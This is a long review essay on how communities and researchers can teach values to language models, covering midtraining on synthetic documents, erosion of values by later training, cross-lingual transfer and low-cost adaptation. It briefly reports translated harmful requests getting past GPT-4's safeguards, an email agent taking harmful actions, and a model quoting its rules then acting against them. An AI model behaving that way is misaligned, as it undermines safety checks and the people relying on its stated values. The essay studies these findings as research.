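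The two researchers belong to Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that wants AI to treat animals with compassion, and they helped create the test they used, ANIMA. At the time, it had 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and research ethics. A judge model, also Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, marks each answer as a pass or fail on up to 13 points, such as whether it considers the animals' interests and offers a less harmful alternative.

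An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model scored 10.2%, and a model trained on the documents scored 76.8%. This difference can't be attributed to the documents alone, because the second model was the Instruct version of Llama, which Meta had already trained to answer questions. Training the base model on ordinary instructions with no particular focus on animals raised its score to between 17% and 20%.

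The Instruct model scored 40.4% after training on pro-animal questions and answers, compared with 76.8% after training on the documents. However, it learned from 5.12 million tokens in the documents and only 0.19 million in the answers, so the amount of text could explain the gap. A fairer test used a control model trained on documents about urban density that were produced in the same way. The model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the control scored 44.8%. This 11-point difference is a more believable estimate of the subject matter's effect.

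The pro-animal model also showed more compassion towards people than the control did, although its documents never mentioned people as objects of concern. This generalisation suggests that the documents strengthened a broad tendency towards kindness, which the model must have learned in pretraining, rather than creating a separate concern for animals.

The researchers found that 5,400 documents linking compassion to AI assistants made the model noticeably more compassionate than 5,400 that discussed animal welfare without mentioning AI. Some of the farming community's documents should therefore show an assistant advising people according to the norm, instead of only describing farmers.

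Compassion for animals is probably not a rare value in pretraining text. Brazilek and Tidmarsh justify their choice partly by saying that this text pays little attention to animal welfare, but they do not measure this. Books, campaigns and online arguments about animal welfare are plentiful in English, and Gemini could write thousands of documents about it from a short template. A later paper from the same group cites a study by Jotautaitė and colleagues in which language models reliably recognised statements that discriminate against animals but rarely condemned them.

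This value seems to be present in the corpus but seldom shapes the assistant's default answers. Researchers could check by classifying the documents in an openly published corpus and counting those that express the value, as others have done for political stances. Without such a count, the animal studies are evidence about a value that the assistant seldom expresses by default, rather than one missing from the pretraining text.

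### Later training can wear a value away

A midtrained model normally goes through a lot of further training, most of it unrelated to the added value. In the first animal study, 2,500 ordinary instruction examples reduced the document-trained model's ANIMA score from 76.8% to 47.9%. After 5,000 examples, it scored 52.2% and the model trained on pro-animal questions and answers scored 51.7%, so the advantage of the documents had disappeared. The question-and-answer model had risen from 40.4% even though the new examples had nothing to do with animals, so ANIMA evidently measures general skill at answering questions as well as compassion.

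In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether the subject of the later training matters. They midtrained a Llama 3.1 model on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals, then trained copies of it on either general helpfulness or coding. Some copies learned from example answers and others by reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The table shows their scores on the 30 English questions in a newer version of ANIMA.

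| Training after the documents | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| 5,000 examples of general helpfulness | 35.7% |
| 5,000 examples of coding | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on 1,500 helpfulness prompts | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on 1,500 coding prompts | 30.3% |

The fall after training on helpfulness examples was statistically significant, but the small rise after training on coding examples was not. One question came from a landowner with several hundred wild horses. The helpfulness-trained model recommended culling and fencing and estimated the cost per animal. The coding-trained model also called culling the fastest method, but it raised the ethical difficulties and suggested fertility control or finding the horses new homes.

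Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training overlaps with moral advice and so overwrites it, whereas coding uses other parts of the model. That may be right, but they did not examine the model's internals, and the helpfulness examples may simply have been poor. The test includes control questions about things that nobody thinks can suffer, where a good answer shows no special concern. The helpfulness-trained model's score on these fell from 56% to 22%. Losing compassion should not lower this score, so the drop suggests more general damage. Two of the model's answers in a sample of 20 were also partly incoherent, which suggests the same.

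Reinforcement learning reduced the score by about half even when the subject was coding, so coding doesn't protect the value in every kind of training. The two reinforcement-learning runs are also hard to compare because they used different scoring models. A second test, of general moral reasoning, is another reason for caution. The paper reports that the coding-trained model led on the test's 67 English questions by 25.5 percentage points in one analysis and 2.8 in another.

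All the scores depend on 30 questions and a single judge model, and the group that designed the test hopes the method will succeed. The study also lacks a model that received the later training without the documents, so we can't tell how much of the documents' effect remained in the helpfulness-trained model, which scored 35.7%. The paper says this model fell below an "untrained" base model, but that base model, which scored 60.2%, had already been trained on the 3,000 documents.

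### Do models return to their pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general explanation for this kind of loss. They argue that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to push them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. Let |*D*<sub>1</sub>| be the size of the pretraining corpus, |*D*<sub>2</sub>| the size of the fine-tuning dataset, and Δ<sub>1</sub> and Δ<sub>2</sub> the amounts by which some later training worsens the model's fit to each. Leaving out constant factors, the theory predicts

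|*D*<sub>1</sub>| · Δ<sub>1</sub> = |*D*<sub>2</sub>| · Δ<sub>2</sub>.

The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring, which stretches less under the same pull. In the 2021 GPT-3 experiment, the pretraining text was about five million times as large as the 80 examples, so later training would disturb the examples' effect about five million times as much as the effect of pretraining. Adding 41 million tokens of documents to the examples would make their spring more than a thousand times stiffer, which would be a strong argument for midtraining.

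These numbers should not be taken literally. The proof assumes that the model learns all the datasets together, but fine-tuning comes after pretraining and usually repeats its examples. It also assumes that text follows a particular statistical distribution, and the researchers call this assumption the theory's main limitation.

Researchers fine-tuned small models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe answers followed by unsafe ones. Models trained on more positive or safe examples had better scores before the second round of training, but their scores fell faster during it and ended up lower. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. In a separate test, models learned answers from an earlier stage of their own fine-tuning more easily than answers from a later stage. This held in every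 comparison, though the difference was sometimes tiny.

The film-review test is weak evidence that models return to their pretraining behavior. A model just trained on negative reviews would write negative reviews anyway, and pretraining text contains both positive and negative ones. The test also did not cover later training that ignores the norm, which is the case the farming community would usually face. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not track elasticity through all of pretraining and alignment.

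An experiment with the trading charter seems to contradict the simple law. Baines and colleagues midtrained one GLM model on documents about clerks who follow the charter and another on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned both on 8,192 assignments in which the two policies always agree. On later assignments where the policies conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

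The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite policy. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. Fewer than 100,000 tokens of contrary examples had outweighed 190 million tokens of documents, so the amount of text did not decide the outcome. The invented charter was also easier to override than the pursuit of profit, a very common motive in pretraining text. This fits the idea that models revert to what they have already learned, although the evidence is only one training run in each direction.

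The law and the experiment may be compatible, because the law describes how well a model predicts text, not how it acts. The model that had stopped following the charter could still explain it and still stated a preference for rules over profit, about as often as before. In a version with reinforcement learning, a Gemma model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. A model could likewise describe the farming community's norm perfectly and still advise someone to repay the cousin, so asking it what the community believes would not reveal the problem.

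The documents still gave some protection in the email agent test. When 2% of the demonstrations contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5 took the harmful action 31% of the time with the documents and 65% without them. When 20% contradicted it, the model returned to its original rate of about 67% despite the documents.

Other results on durability conflict. Baines and colleagues report that Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found such effects can survive reinforcement learning, while Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found they tend to disappear when a model learns to reason. In the study by Tice and colleagues, much of the benefit of text about well-behaved AIs survived training on more than two million example conversations.

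Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect their result was worse because they added documents to a model that had already been through instruction training. But their group's later study seems to have started from a base model, and the score still fell sharply. The amount of text is at least as likely a reason, since even the smallest collection Tice and colleagues used was over a hundred times as large.

The community can avoid the most obvious danger by training the model on its hundred answers last, after all the general training. Then only later fine-tuning by someone else can weaken what the model learned from them. If a company continues training the model, the community would have to test the model's advice again.

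### Who can write the missing text

Language models wrote all the documents in these experiments, and they have the same gaps as the model the documents are supposed to improve. A model trained on very little text about the farming community's norm might fill its stories with more familiar customs. Midtraining would then thoroughly teach those customs as if they were the community's own.

The trading charter shows that a generator can write about something absent from its training text. Every prompt included the full text of the rules, so the models only had to apply them. The community could likewise include a page about its norm in every prompt.

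The charter lists every condition, so a judge model can check a document against it. Even so, Baines and colleagues had to tell the generators several times not to invent further reasons for choosing or rejecting a crew, and about a fifth of the documents failed the checks. One page about gifts cannot cover every case. It might not mention funerals, loans of tools or help from a married daughter. The generator would have to fill in the missing rules, and a judge model would have no better basis for checking them.

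A community's choice of generator may also matter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave the same templates to three models and trained on the resulting documents. Training on documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7% on ANIMA, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast. They conclude that some models write better training documents than others. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also the judge and may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own writing, and each condition had only one training run. If the effect is real, part of what a model learns comes from the generator's habits rather than the statement of values.

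Text written by members would avoid this problem, but none of these four studies tried it. The amount may be manageable. The collection about animals came to roughly three million tokens, which would take about a hundred words from each of the community's twenty thousand people, including children. Matching the 41 million tokens that Li and colleagues used would take about 1,500 words from each person. A few hundred people could also record longer accounts of gifts they have received, quarrels about them and what the elders decided.

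As a compromise, members could write up several hundred real cases and have a language model produce variations on them in other settings and forms. The prompt would then contain examples of judgement as well as a rule. Thirty members could check a collection of three thousand documents by reading a hundred each. They would mainly look for mistakes that an outsider would miss, such as a story in which a grateful family follows the norm and then sends its neighbour a sack of grain at harvest.

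## Whether a value taught in one language appears in others

Few documents describe the farming community's norm, and the community probably speaks a language with little written text, which the model would handle badly. If the members write their hundred answers in the national language, the norm has to transfer to their own language before it can help a farmer who speaks nothing else. If they write in their own language, the norm has to transfer to the national language before a doctor or lender from the city will encounter it.

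Values can also carry over when the community doesn't want them to. A company that fine-tunes an assistant in English to recommend paying debts promptly may change the assistant's advice in the community's language too.

### Shared internal representations

A multilingual model uses the same parameters for every language. It turns each sentence into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a neuron in the model responds according to how well that vector matches the neuron's weights. Training on an English sentence with vector *x*<sub>en</sub> shifts the weights along that vector. For a sentence in another language, with vector *x*<sub>L</sub>, the neuron's response then changes by

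(*x*<sub>en</sub> · *x*<sub>L</sub>) / (*x*<sub>en</sub> · *x*<sub>en</sub>)

times as much as for the English one. This fraction is 1 if the model represents the two sentences identically, 0 if the representations have nothing in common, and negative if they point in opposite directions. Real models have many neurons in many layers, so the formula is only a sketch of what happens.

A model trained on plenty of text in two languages tends to represent "My cousin paid my hospital bill" similarly in both. If it has seen little text in one of them, it has had less chance to learn that the two versions mean the same thing, so training in English should have less effect in that language. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) calls transfer "neither uniform nor guaranteed" and lists the mix of pretraining data and how close the languages are among the factors it depends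 on.

### English training tested in 17 languages

Training models in English to avoid toxic language was an early success in carrying a value into other languages. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) used DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same text. The models then continued prompts in 17 languages, 25 times per prompt. For mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over the languages. The reduction was smaller in larger models, such as Llama 3, where the chance fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The researchers think this is because they trained less than 2% of the larger models' parameters.

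They also looked for the cause inside mGPT. They identified 36 of its 196,608 neurons that promoted toxic words, often in several languages at once. These neurons were active on toxic prompts in many languages before training and much less active afterwards. When the researchers suppressed the 36 neurons without any training, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. This is good causal evidence that the languages share the neurons behind toxic output.

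If transfer depends on shared representations, it should be strongest in languages where the model represents sentences much as it represents their English versions. Li and colleagues used 200 translated prompts to measure how often they could identify the English version of a sentence from the model's representation of it in another language. This accuracy correlated with the reduction in toxicity at 0.73, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages. The reduction was smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining. But the languages with the largest reductions, such as Spanish and German, are also closely related to English, so the correlation can't separate the effect of more pretraining text from that of similarity to English.

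The same check needs only a couple of hundred translated sentences, so the community could run it before paying for fine-tuning. The result would be a rough guide at best. Toxicity is a favourable case for transfer, because the model had already learned toxic language in many languages and only had to suppress it. The study included no low-resource languages, because its automatic toxicity scorer did not support them.

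### Languages with little text

Safety training carries over much less reliably to low-resource languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies. In one of these, from 2023, Yong and colleagues translated harmful English requests into other languages and gave them to GPT-4. The requests got past its safeguards 79% of the time in low-resource languages but less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones. GPT-4 is now an old model, and ordinary users don't translate requests to evade safeguards. But the review also describes a model that could harm them, because it recommended toxic local products as safe in Hausa.

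Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, directly measured the internal match between English and each of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each language, including English, they averaged a model's internal activity over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over safe prompts. They then calculated how much of the English difference also appeared in the other language, using the same fraction as above with these differences in place of single sentences.

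Less than 10% of the English signal remained in 11 of the 12 combinations of three models and four languages, and the figure was negative in six of them. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, where 27% remained. Native speakers also rewrote the harmful prompts with local expressions, but this changed the figures by at most about three percentage points. In these models, the change of language seems to have been a bigger obstacle than culturally specific wording.

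Oppong and colleagues examined the models' internal activity rather than their answers, and a model might refuse a request through a mechanism their measure misses. Still, their measurements are consistent with the high success rate of translated requests. If the same pattern holds for other values, training on a hundred answers in English would do little to help a farmer who asks about the hospital bill in the community's language.

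Teaching the model that language first could also weaken its safety training. The review cites work by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning on a new language had this effect, even though the new text was harmless. This is another reason for a community to teach its norm last.

### From a majority language into a smaller one

Seawell and colleagues' study of compassion for animals offers some evidence that training in English can weaken a value in other languages. They fine-tuned their document-trained Llama model on English-only examples of either general helpfulness or coding, but also tested it on 84 questions in languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese.

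| Training after the documents | English questions | Non-English questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| General helpfulness, in English | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| Coding, in English | 65.2% | 48.6% |

Helpfulness training removed about 41% of the score in both columns, although none of its examples were in the other languages. The examples evidently damaged something the languages share. As in English, this may have been general skill at answering questions as well as compassion. The results for individual languages are too uncertain to rank, since each comes from only three to ten questions.

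Seawell and colleagues conclude that midtraining taught the model a value that holds across languages. The evidence for this is weaker, because they did not give the non-English questions to a model not trained on the animal documents. Some or all of the 38.6% could come from ordinary pretraining.

The researchers' second test, of general moral reasoning, also has 67 questions each in Malay and Hindi. In the analysis where the coding-trained model led the helpfulness-trained model by only 2.8 points in English, it trailed by 5.3 points in Hindi, though neither difference was statistically significant. The coding-trained model answered Hindi questions in Hindi 60% of the time, compared with only 23% for the helpfulness-trained model. For both models, answers in Hindi scored 22 to 27 points lower than answers in English, so the coding-trained model apparently lost points because it answered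 in Hindi more often.

The researchers attribute the lower scores to poor Hindi from models fine-tuned only in English. The judge model might also have been harsher on Hindi answers, whatever their content. Either way, even a perfect English answer about the hospital bill is useless to a farmer who can't read English, and a test that gives it full marks would hide the problem. The farming community should record the language of every answer and score answers in its own language separately.

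The erosion of compassion was an accident, but the same process could overwrite a local norm that a model had learned. Developers want some values to carry over to every language, such as refusing to help somebody make a bomb. If the English examples also advise repaying relatives promptly, that advice might carry over too.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, found that transfer between high- and low-resource languages was mostly from high to low. They studied seven concepts, including fairness and truthfulness, in 16 languages. For each concept and language, they calculated a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good examples from bad ones, then tested whether the direction from one language also worked in another. Chichewa made up only 0.00007% of the smallest model's pretraining text, but even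 that model identified the good example in Chichewa 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

However, Xu and colleagues had machine-translated all the examples from English, so the trace they found in Chichewa was of English-language ideas about fairness, which might differ from a Chichewa speaker's own. Xu and colleagues recommend against letting one language dominate the pretraining text too heavily, partly because this could undermine cultural diversity.

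### From a small language outwards

For a community's norm to reach speakers of other languages, a model has to learn it from text in the community's language and apply it in the others. This looks harder than transfer in the reverse direction, because the model handles the community's language poorly and the opposite advice is common in the other languages. Researchers have also tested it much less.

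In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025) came close to such a test, but with cultural facts instead of values. They pretrained a model with half a billion parameters on English Wikipedia, then continued training separate copies in Korean, Chinese, Tibetan and Mongolian. The training text included translated sentence pairs. In one version, each sentence appeared next to its translation, and in the other, the same sentences were scattered as separate documents. Because both versions contain the same text, any advantage of the first should come from transfer between the languages.

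Knowledge of all four cultures carried over into English. English text clearly improved answers in Korean and Chinese but helped much less in Tibetan and Mongolian. So for the two low-resource languages, more knowledge transferred to English than from it, the reverse of what Xu and colleagues found for value concepts.

The two results may be compatible if information carries over from the language with more text about it to the language with less. Allowing for the size of each corpus, facts about Tibetan culture appeared about 60 times as often in the Tibetan text as in the English text. The facts that carried over into English had appeared 4.7 times on average in the other language, compared with 2.2 times for all the facts tested. The value concepts, by contrast, originated in English. If this explanation is right, the farming community's norm could carry over into English if there were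 enough text about it in the community's language.

This is encouraging, but each copy went through about 750 million tokens of further training, far more than the community could write. The experiment also used a very small model and tested it only on factual questions, not advice. Still, the community could easily copy one part of the design by writing each answer in both languages, one directly after the other. The experiment did not test whether this helps in fine-tuning as it did in pretraining.

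An earlier experiment did measure values. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) fine-tuned the multilingual model mT5 on Wikipedia, Bible and Quran text in languages such as Farsi, Korean, Hindi and Russian, then tested it in 13 languages with 237 questions based on the World Values Survey. Training in one language often changed the answers in others, but the changes did not look like particular values spreading between languages. After fine-tuning on 10,000 Korean Bible sentences, the smallest model changed 42% of its answers in Korean and 60% in Vietnamese.

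On average, only 14% of the changes occurred with just one training language, so most did not depend on the choice of language. The amount of text mattered more than its language or source. This suggests that much of the effect was a general disturbance of weakly held answers. A community that fine-tunes a model in its own language and sees the English answers change should therefore check that they moved towards the norm it was teaching.

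The choice of bridging language might also matter. *MET* (2026) trained a model in moral reasoning in one language at a time and tested it in six. Training in Korean improved the score in Hindi by 2.1 points and vice versa, which the study attributes to their similar word order. The changes were only +0.8 and −0.4 between Chinese and Korean, whose speakers share a Confucian heritage. The study concludes that similar languages help transfer but similar cultures don't. However, these differences are small, and six languages are too few to separate the effects of language and culture. *MET* also conflicts with *An Experimental Study on the Influence of Culture on Cross-Lingual Sentiment Transfer* (2026), which found over more than 300 training runs that greater cultural distance predicted worse transfer, independently of other factors. That study tested whether models could recognise positive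 and negative opinions, so it isn't direct evidence about moral advice.

### Asking in a group's own language

Asking a question in a society's language can bring out values the model already associates with that language's speakers, but the effect is modest. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' answers in English and local languages with survey results from 16 societies. Using local languages raised the average correlation with the differences between societies by 0.04 to 0.12, depending on the model. It also made the models' answers vary more from one society to another, as people's answers do. In a closer check with four societies and four languages, this extra variation matched the real differences better in two models but not in the other two.

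*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after testing eight models on 27 countries where people mainly speak Chinese, Arabic, Spanish or English. Native-language prompts improved accuracy on average, but unevenly, and the study calls them "only a partial remedy". They seem to work only if the model is already good at the language, which makes them least useful to speakers of small languages.

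The language of a prompt can even shift models' advice in opposite directions. In one comparison from the advice experiment in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, every prompt named the user's country and only the language varied. Using the local language instead of English made Claude's advice less individualist by 0.14 points on the study's scale, and Gemini's more individualist by the same amount. Naming the country had a much larger effect than changing the language in all three models tested. The farming community would probably do better to mention itself in its prompts than to rely on its language to bring out its norm.

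Models express different values in different languages, even without being asked to represent a culture. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages, controlling for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Claude's answers were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more encouragement and polite language, and most rigorous in English and Russian, with more corrections and requests for evidence. The Decoder's report on the study pointed out that another Claude model had labelled the values, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out that the language affected the labels.

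The study also does not establish that these differences match what speakers want. Anthropic suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data. If so, some of the variation would come from values failing to transfer rather than from adaptation to local custom. Warmth and rigour also describe a model's manner as much as its judgement. A model could answer a farmer more warmly in the community's language than in English and still advise repaying the cousin.

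## The case for methods that communities can afford and control

The company that builds a model decides how it answers by default, and a community of twenty thousand farmers has little chance of influencing that decision. Values differ between groups, and if a few institutions set one standard for everyone, people with other values have to correct or ignore advice written for somebody else. Training a new model from scratch for each group costs too much, so groups need an affordable way to adapt an existing one.

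Solaiman and Dennison argued in 2021 that there is no universal standard for harmful content and that no single entity should decide how models behave everywhere. They concluded that a method of adjusting models should be feasible for many people, especially those whom developers had harmed or overlooked. Training from scratch for each purpose would not scale, they said, and it would be hard to find enough text that reflected the desired behaviour. They offered PALMS as a relatively low-cost alternative.

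Although one values-targeted dataset is small, they called it "a difficult feat" to write one for each of the many peoples whom language models affect. They also warned that anyone who sets positions for a large group risks marginalising the minorities within it.

### Whether one standard is a burden

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that people prefer with the answers that models give. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples, totalling 15,000 people, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked one of four answers to each. For example, some answers leaned towards religion and tradition, and others towards reason and social change.

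People's preferences varied widely within every country, but when 21 models answered the same requests in English, all leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people had average preferences within the models' range.

The figure probably exaggerates the mismatch. Only about 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned these values, so even people who chose at random would have differed a lot from one another. Most people's averages also lay near the balanced middle, where random choices would put them. But chance can't explain why all 21 models leaned the same way. People who share that leaning get suitable answers by default, while others have to ask for them.

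A single standard would also be much easier for outsiders to examine than ten thousand privately trained models. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters.

### What adaptation costs

Training a language model takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens the model processes. This rule of thumb comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. An Nvidia A100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in data centres, performs about 125 trillion operations a second at 40% of its peak speed.

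The table applies this estimate to a model with eight billion parameters and assumes a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. For the survey adapter, it uses the measured time that *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports for the 11-billion-parameter Bielik model, which Czolgowski and Iyasele trained on 1,180 survey answers.

| Training | Time on one GPU | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 80 written answers, two passes | 23 seconds | 1 cent |
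| Survey adapter | 13.6 minutes | 45 cents |
| 3 million tokens of documents | 19 minutes | 64 cents |
| 41 million tokens of documents | 4.4 hours | $9 |
| 500 million tokens of documents | 53 hours | $107 |
| Pretraining on 500 billion tokens | 6 years | $107,000 |
| Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens | 180 years | $3.2 million |

The three document rows match collections from the midtraining experiments. Meta reported using about 15 trillion tokens to pretrain its Llama 3 models. Actual costs would be higher because the estimates leave out failed runs, storage and staff, and because the leading models have far more than eight billion parameters.

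Pretraining from scratch would cost the farming community at least $160 per person. A national government could afford that, but the main obstacle is the shortage of text written by the community. Each member would have to write 750 million tokens to fill a corpus of 15 trillion, so nearly all the text would have to come from outsiders. The new model would therefore start with much the same defaults as existing ones.

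Most of the cost of adapting a model comes from writing the answers. If each of the community's hundred answers takes two hours to draft, discuss and check, that is 200 hours of work. At the $28 to $90 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid people to compare answers, this would cost between $5,600 and $18,000, thousands of times as much as the GPU time. Language models can write documents for midtraining more cheaply, but community members still have to check them.

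Communities also face costs after training. Running a rented GPU continuously would cost about $17,500 a year at the same price, although a small model can run on cheaper equipment. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so a community that changes models has to train and test again. Testing can take longer than training. Czolgowski and Iyasele needed 48.6 minutes of GPU time for the first test of their three models, compared with 4.9 and 13.6 minutes to train their two adapters.

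### Who can fine-tune a model

Anyone with a suitable computer can download and fine-tune an open-weight model, subject to its licence. Czolgowski and Iyasele reduced the memory needed to about 6–8 gigabytes per model by storing each parameter in four bits and training only an adapter. Many gaming computers have that much graphics memory.

Limited skill and software problems can still make fine-tuning difficult. Czolgowski and Iyasele had to leave Gemma out of their fine-tuning even though they are data scientists with a university computing cluster, so the farming community will probably need technical help. An open-weight model may also perform poorly in the community's language.

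A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Customers can fine-tune it only if the developer sells that service, and the developer decides which models to include, what training data to accept and when to withdraw a model. The customer never receives the fine-tuned parameters. Outside researchers have fine-tuned GPT-4o this way, but the developer may not offer fine-tuning for its successor.

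Relying on such a service is risky. Solaiman and Dennison advised readers to reproduce their 2021 results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models from it in January 2024. A community that had fine-tuned one of those models would have lost it and been left with only its 80 answers.

### Asking the public for principles

A community could instead try to influence the standard that a developer applies to everyone. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt, in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. The sample matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI.

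Participants voted on one another's statements through Polis, an online platform for finding agreement. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants had to cast at least 30 votes before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive statements, which left 275.

Polis sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement *s* by

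GAC(*s*) = Π<sub>*g*</sub> *P*(agree | *g*, *s*),

where GAC stands for group-aware consensus, *P* is the estimated probability that a member of group *g* agrees, and the formula multiplies these probabilities over all groups. Suppose 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 76% of all participants would support it, but its score would be only 0.45, well below the effective threshold of 0.723.

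*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The score is stricter than a simple majority, but it protects only groups large enough to appear as separate clusters. In a country of five million, a sample of this size would include about four members of the farming community. Even if all four voted against a statement, they would hardly change its score, and a norm that only they supported would not pass.

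The researchers turned the successful statements into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses during training to judge its own answers. They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts, but the public one put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

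The publicly guided model showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two scored almost the same in language and mathematics. But the researchers did not measure how well either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle. The experiment is good evidence that public input can change a model, but weaker evidence that the model does what the public asked.

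OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, and a model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's written rules, the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure is the share of answer pairs ranked in the same order, random guessing would give 50%. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

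Participants had some influence but no control, because OpenAI decided after internal review to adopt some of the resulting proposals, postpone others and reject the rest. It did not check the final proposals with the participants, all of whom had to read English. It also focused on preferences that people shared and left their disagreements for later research.

The Collective Intelligence Project has since put more effort into testing models. *Democracy and AI*, the organisation's own review of 2025, reports that it held six rounds of discussion that year with over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries. The review also reports that it helped launch Samiksha, a project in India with more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and over 100,000 human evaluations. The organisation also runs Weval, which lets communities write their own tests.

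Writing a test for language models could suit the farming community well. Its members could write fifty questions about gifts and debts, with notes on what a good answer contains, and reuse them with every new model. They would not need access to a model's parameters, and they would also learn from the results whether fine-tuning was necessary.

### Why choosing between answers is not enough

Developers often learn people's values by asking them to choose between answers that models have written. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues published PRISM, a dataset of 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people, who spoke with 21 models. The researchers gave more attention to values and demographic balance than most creators of such datasets do, but people can't choose a value that none of the answers expresses.

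If a model expresses a value in a share *q* of its answers, the chance that at least one of four independent answers expresses it is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>4</sup>.

Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged over models, only 15% of sets of four answers contained one with traditional values. We would expect this if about 4% of single answers expressed such values. If one answer in a million expressed the farming community's norm, about four sets in a million would contain it.

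Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets that included a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. The researchers then trained Llama models to favour particular values, using prompts from PRISM. When the training answers were written independently, even by 21 models, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the originals in about half of comparisons, as chance would predict. When the answers were deliberately varied, they did so in about 70–90%. GPT-4o picked the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from the data but not whether people would be satisfied.

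Using this method, the researchers built Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and the rest are in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement as well as averages.

The researchers believe the models already knew about the missing values and left them out by default. The improvement supports this, and it fits the selection account. But a model that doesn't know the farming community's norm can't include it in a varied set of answers, so members would have to write at least one answer themselves, as the writer did for PALMS. For a rare value, a hundred answers written by members may be more useful than thousands of choices between answers from models.

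### Data that a community keeps

Community members who write down their norms may want a say in what happens to the text. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, faced this issue when it developed speech recognition for the Māori language. In 2018, it invited people to record themselves reading phrases aloud, and about 2,500 contributed some 300 hours of recordings in ten days.

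Te Hiku Media looks after the recordings under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori word for guardianship, and does not treat them as property to sell or as public data. People who want to use the data need permission, and the benefits should go back to the Māori people it came from. The broadcaster says open licences can favour large companies, because many Indigenous people lack the resources to exploit open data themselves.

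The project is evidence that a community organisation can collect training data on a useful scale and set its own conditions for access. A similar arrangement would let the farming community share its answers with a university but withhold them from a lending company. The project did not test whether a model can learn values, because it dealt with speech recognition.

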